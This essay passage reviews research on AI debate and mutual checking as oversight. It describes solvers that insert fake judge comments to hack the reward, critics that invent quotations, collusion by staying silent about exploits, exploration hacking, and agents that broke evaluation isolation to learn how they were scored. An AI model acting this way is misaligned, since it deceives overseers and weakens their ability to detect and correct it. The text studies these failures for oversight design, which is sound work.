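The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it made a larger difference later in training. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters when there are no correct answers to check against, because nobody can then tell when to stop training.

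Some of the delay may have come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. They ran only four debate runs and three baseline runs. But when the judge saw two solutions side by side without a critique, hacking set in faster than in the baseline. Critics that did not train along with the solver did not help either.

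The critic could also hack the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

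The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply, even though the solver's replies relied partly on capital letters and accusations. A reply can therefore undo some of the damage from a dishonest critic, though neither side argued as the researchers had hoped.

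Part of the difficulty is apparently that a critic can recognise a wrong answer and still fail to persuade the judge. In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

Concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues had a less favourable outcome. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver in those experiments became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier maths problems, most of which their model could solve before training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) confirms that models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to exploit language-model judges that have had no special training, even on school-level maths.

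### Better judgement or only persuasion

Debate is worth using only if the judge does better with it than without it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on code and logic problems, without training the debaters. Debate improved the verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. The judge may therefore have benefited mainly from a second opinion from a model that was better at judging answers.

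*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a separate account of the same researchers' work, compares debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate was better only when the judge was above a certain level of capability, so the judges that most need help may be unable to use it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed might also believe that US policy in the 1970s supported only exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in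 three turns of up to 100 words each.

| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Accuracy improved after debate even though the true and the false side had equally capable advocates, which suggests that people were not persuaded at random. But 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for a reward, because guessing would get half the answers right. The comparison with a single adviser also exaggerates the benefit of debate, because the people in the debate group started about ten points lower. When they answered a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave no evidence that the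 increase was more than chance.

The models acting as judges did not benefit consistently, and voting or discussion among several of them did not significantly help. In panels of similar models, minorities with the correct answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer adopted the correct one, even when the correct minorities were more confident. The reverse happened in diverse panels. Adding similar judges may therefore reinforce a persuasive mistake.

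Earlier studies also had mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' summary, short debates did not help people answer reading questions, but later debates did help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used that setting and reported the improvement described in its title. But a debater who can see the text can quote the passage that settles the question, which is different from being more capable than the judge.

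The central claim also has some direct support. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that language models were most persuasive to judges when they defended what they believed, but that they could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the opposite side. A judge who rewards argument quality could therefore reward the wrong debater.

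### Why opponents might stop opposing each other

All of these experiments assume that the critic tries to win. If it kept quiet about exploits, the solver could use them freely. Two debaters can't both gain from this kind of cooperation while their rewards sum to zero. Irving and colleagues considered also rewarding both debaters when they both seemed honest, but warned that they could then collude by making consistent false statements. They add that repeating debates between the same agents does not change the best strategy as long as each debate is zero-sum.

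Most systems of checkers are not zero-sum. Suppose two agents review each other's work, and both use exploits. In each round, an agent earns 1 if its own work passes and an additional $b$ if it reports the other's exploit. They meet again after each round with probability $\delta$, and once one of them has reported, both report in every later round. Permanent silence earns each agent $1/(1-\delta)$ in total. An agent that reports in the first round earns $1+b$ at once and $b$ in each later round. Silence therefore pays at least as well if

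$$\frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge 1 + b + \frac{\delta b}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge b$$

If $b$ is 0.5 and the agents meet again with probability 0.9, an agent earns 10 by staying silent and 6 by reporting. If they meet again with probability 0.2, it earns 1.25 by staying silent and about 1.63 by reporting. Developers can discourage collusion by keeping agents from meeting repeatedly or by rewarding reports more. But if $b$ is above 1, the two agents earn more by reporting each other in every round than by doing honest work that passes, so they have a reason to keep producing exploits for each other to find.

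In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services with separate tasks. He argues that collusion among such systems would be fragile, because developers can give them different training, information and roles, and can prevent them from remembering earlier exchanges. Every participant in a conspiracy would then have to recognise the plan and stay silent, with no private channel for agreeing on it. For example, if ten checkers each have an independent 20% chance of reporting an exploit, there is an 89% chance that at least one will report it.

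The weak point is the assumption that the checkers are independent. If the ten checkers are copies of one model and respond identically to the same evidence, the chance of a report remains 20%. Copies can also coordinate without communicating, since each can infer what the others will do from what it would do itself. Models from different developers may be less alike, but the results on shared errors showed that they can make many of the same mistakes. Memory requirements also favour using copies. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both debaters, and separate models would have doubled the memory needed.

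Their experiment shows that copies can still oppose each other. One prompt instructed the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end the reward for winning had overridden this instruction and the critic rarely conceded anything. A prompt instructing it to attack produced the same behaviour.

In a further test, closer to collusion, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to make the judge accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. At first, the critic often missed glaring errors or conceded to faulty maths. After training, the solver no longer followed its instruction, and its peak accuracy was about as high as without the misleading prompts. But the critic kept inventing errors, which made the judge less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this test relatively mild because they put the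 bad aim in a prompt. A shared aim learned in earlier training might be harder to remove.

A model with such an aim might not maximise its reward in training. AISI describes a form of this called exploration hacking, in which an agent holds back its best answer so that further training will not change its behaviour. In a debate, the critic might avoid producing a decisive counterargument that it could find. The judge would then reach the wrong conclusion, and training could not reinforce an argument that never appeared. AISI suggests testing for this by freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, the debaters were probably not holding back.

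### Leniency without an agreement

A checker can also be unintentionally lenient towards another model. Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that language-model judges are lenient towards models that share their mistakes. The judges may miss these mistakes because they make them too, or they may favour models similar to themselves.

Giving the judge the correct answer would help separate the two explanations. A judge that is lenient only because it shares the mistake should become stricter when given the answer, while one that favours models like itself would continue to accept work that the answer shows is wrong. Tests or reference answers can correct a shared mistake, but a judge that favours similar models would need a different incentive or have to be replaced.

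Zero-sum rewards do not solve this problem, because they apply only to the debaters, not the judge. The solver and the critic can compete while both learn which arguments appeal to a judge trained on similar data. Kenton and colleagues used a judge and debaters with similar architectures and training in their experiments, and they note that a large gap in ability between the overseer and the agents might lead to different kinds of failure.

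### Agents that got around their isolation

Drexler's argument assumes that developers can control which agents communicate. That control failed on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during an evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

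Nobody had assigned these agents to check each other, so the incident does not show that checkers would abandon their role. The agents could all use information about the scorer, whereas in a debate one agent wins only if the other loses. Still, the incident is strong evidence that developers should not assume agents are isolated. Agents with a channel between them can make repeated contact and share any trick that one of them discovers. If the agents included checkers, the policies could also learn through the channel what the checkers look for.

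The exchange also left investigators a large record to examine. A conspiracy that needs many messages is easier to detect than one in which copies behave alike without communicating, if someone monitors the messages in time to intervene.

### Treating the checks as an institution

Since every checker can fail, some people argue for treating reward hacking as a problem of institutional design. On this view, developers should try to build better checkers and also design reporting rules that let agents earn more reward by honestly reporting problems than by hiding exploits. An agent given an impossible task, such as one that needs a missing file, can earn reward only by cheating, so it should be able to appeal against the task or against a faulty scorer.

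To discourage frivolous appeals, developers would require the agent to attach evidence that a separate checker can verify, and to state the probability $q$ that the appeal will succeed. The penalty is the Brier score, $(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent minimises its average penalty by stating its real estimate. For example, if the true chance of success is 10%, the average penalty is 0.09 for an agent that states 10% and 0.73 for one that states 90%. But the score rewards the agent for predicting the checker's decision, which may differ from the truth. An agent could also avoid the penalty by never appealing, so developers would have to include some tasks that they know to be impossible and penalise agents that do not appeal.

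After finishing a task, the agent would write a confession and earn a separate reward for accurately reporting any exploit it used. Meanwhile, a checker would examine the work independently. Each would predict the other's report, and a stronger checker would resolve disagreements. Exploits that the agent confesses but the checker misses would be especially useful because they reveal gaps in the checker. Developers could then add these exploits to an archive for future tests.

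These rewards are not zero-sum, so they allow a kind of collusion that debate rules out. If the agent never confesses and the checker never reports anything, each predicts the other perfectly and both get the best possible Brier score, while the agent keeps the reward for its exploits. They can drift into this pattern without exchanging messages.

Random audits by the stronger checker are meant to prevent this. As in the inspection game, audits deter the agent only if they happen often enough. Even constant auditing does not deter the agent from using an exploit that the stronger checker never recognises.
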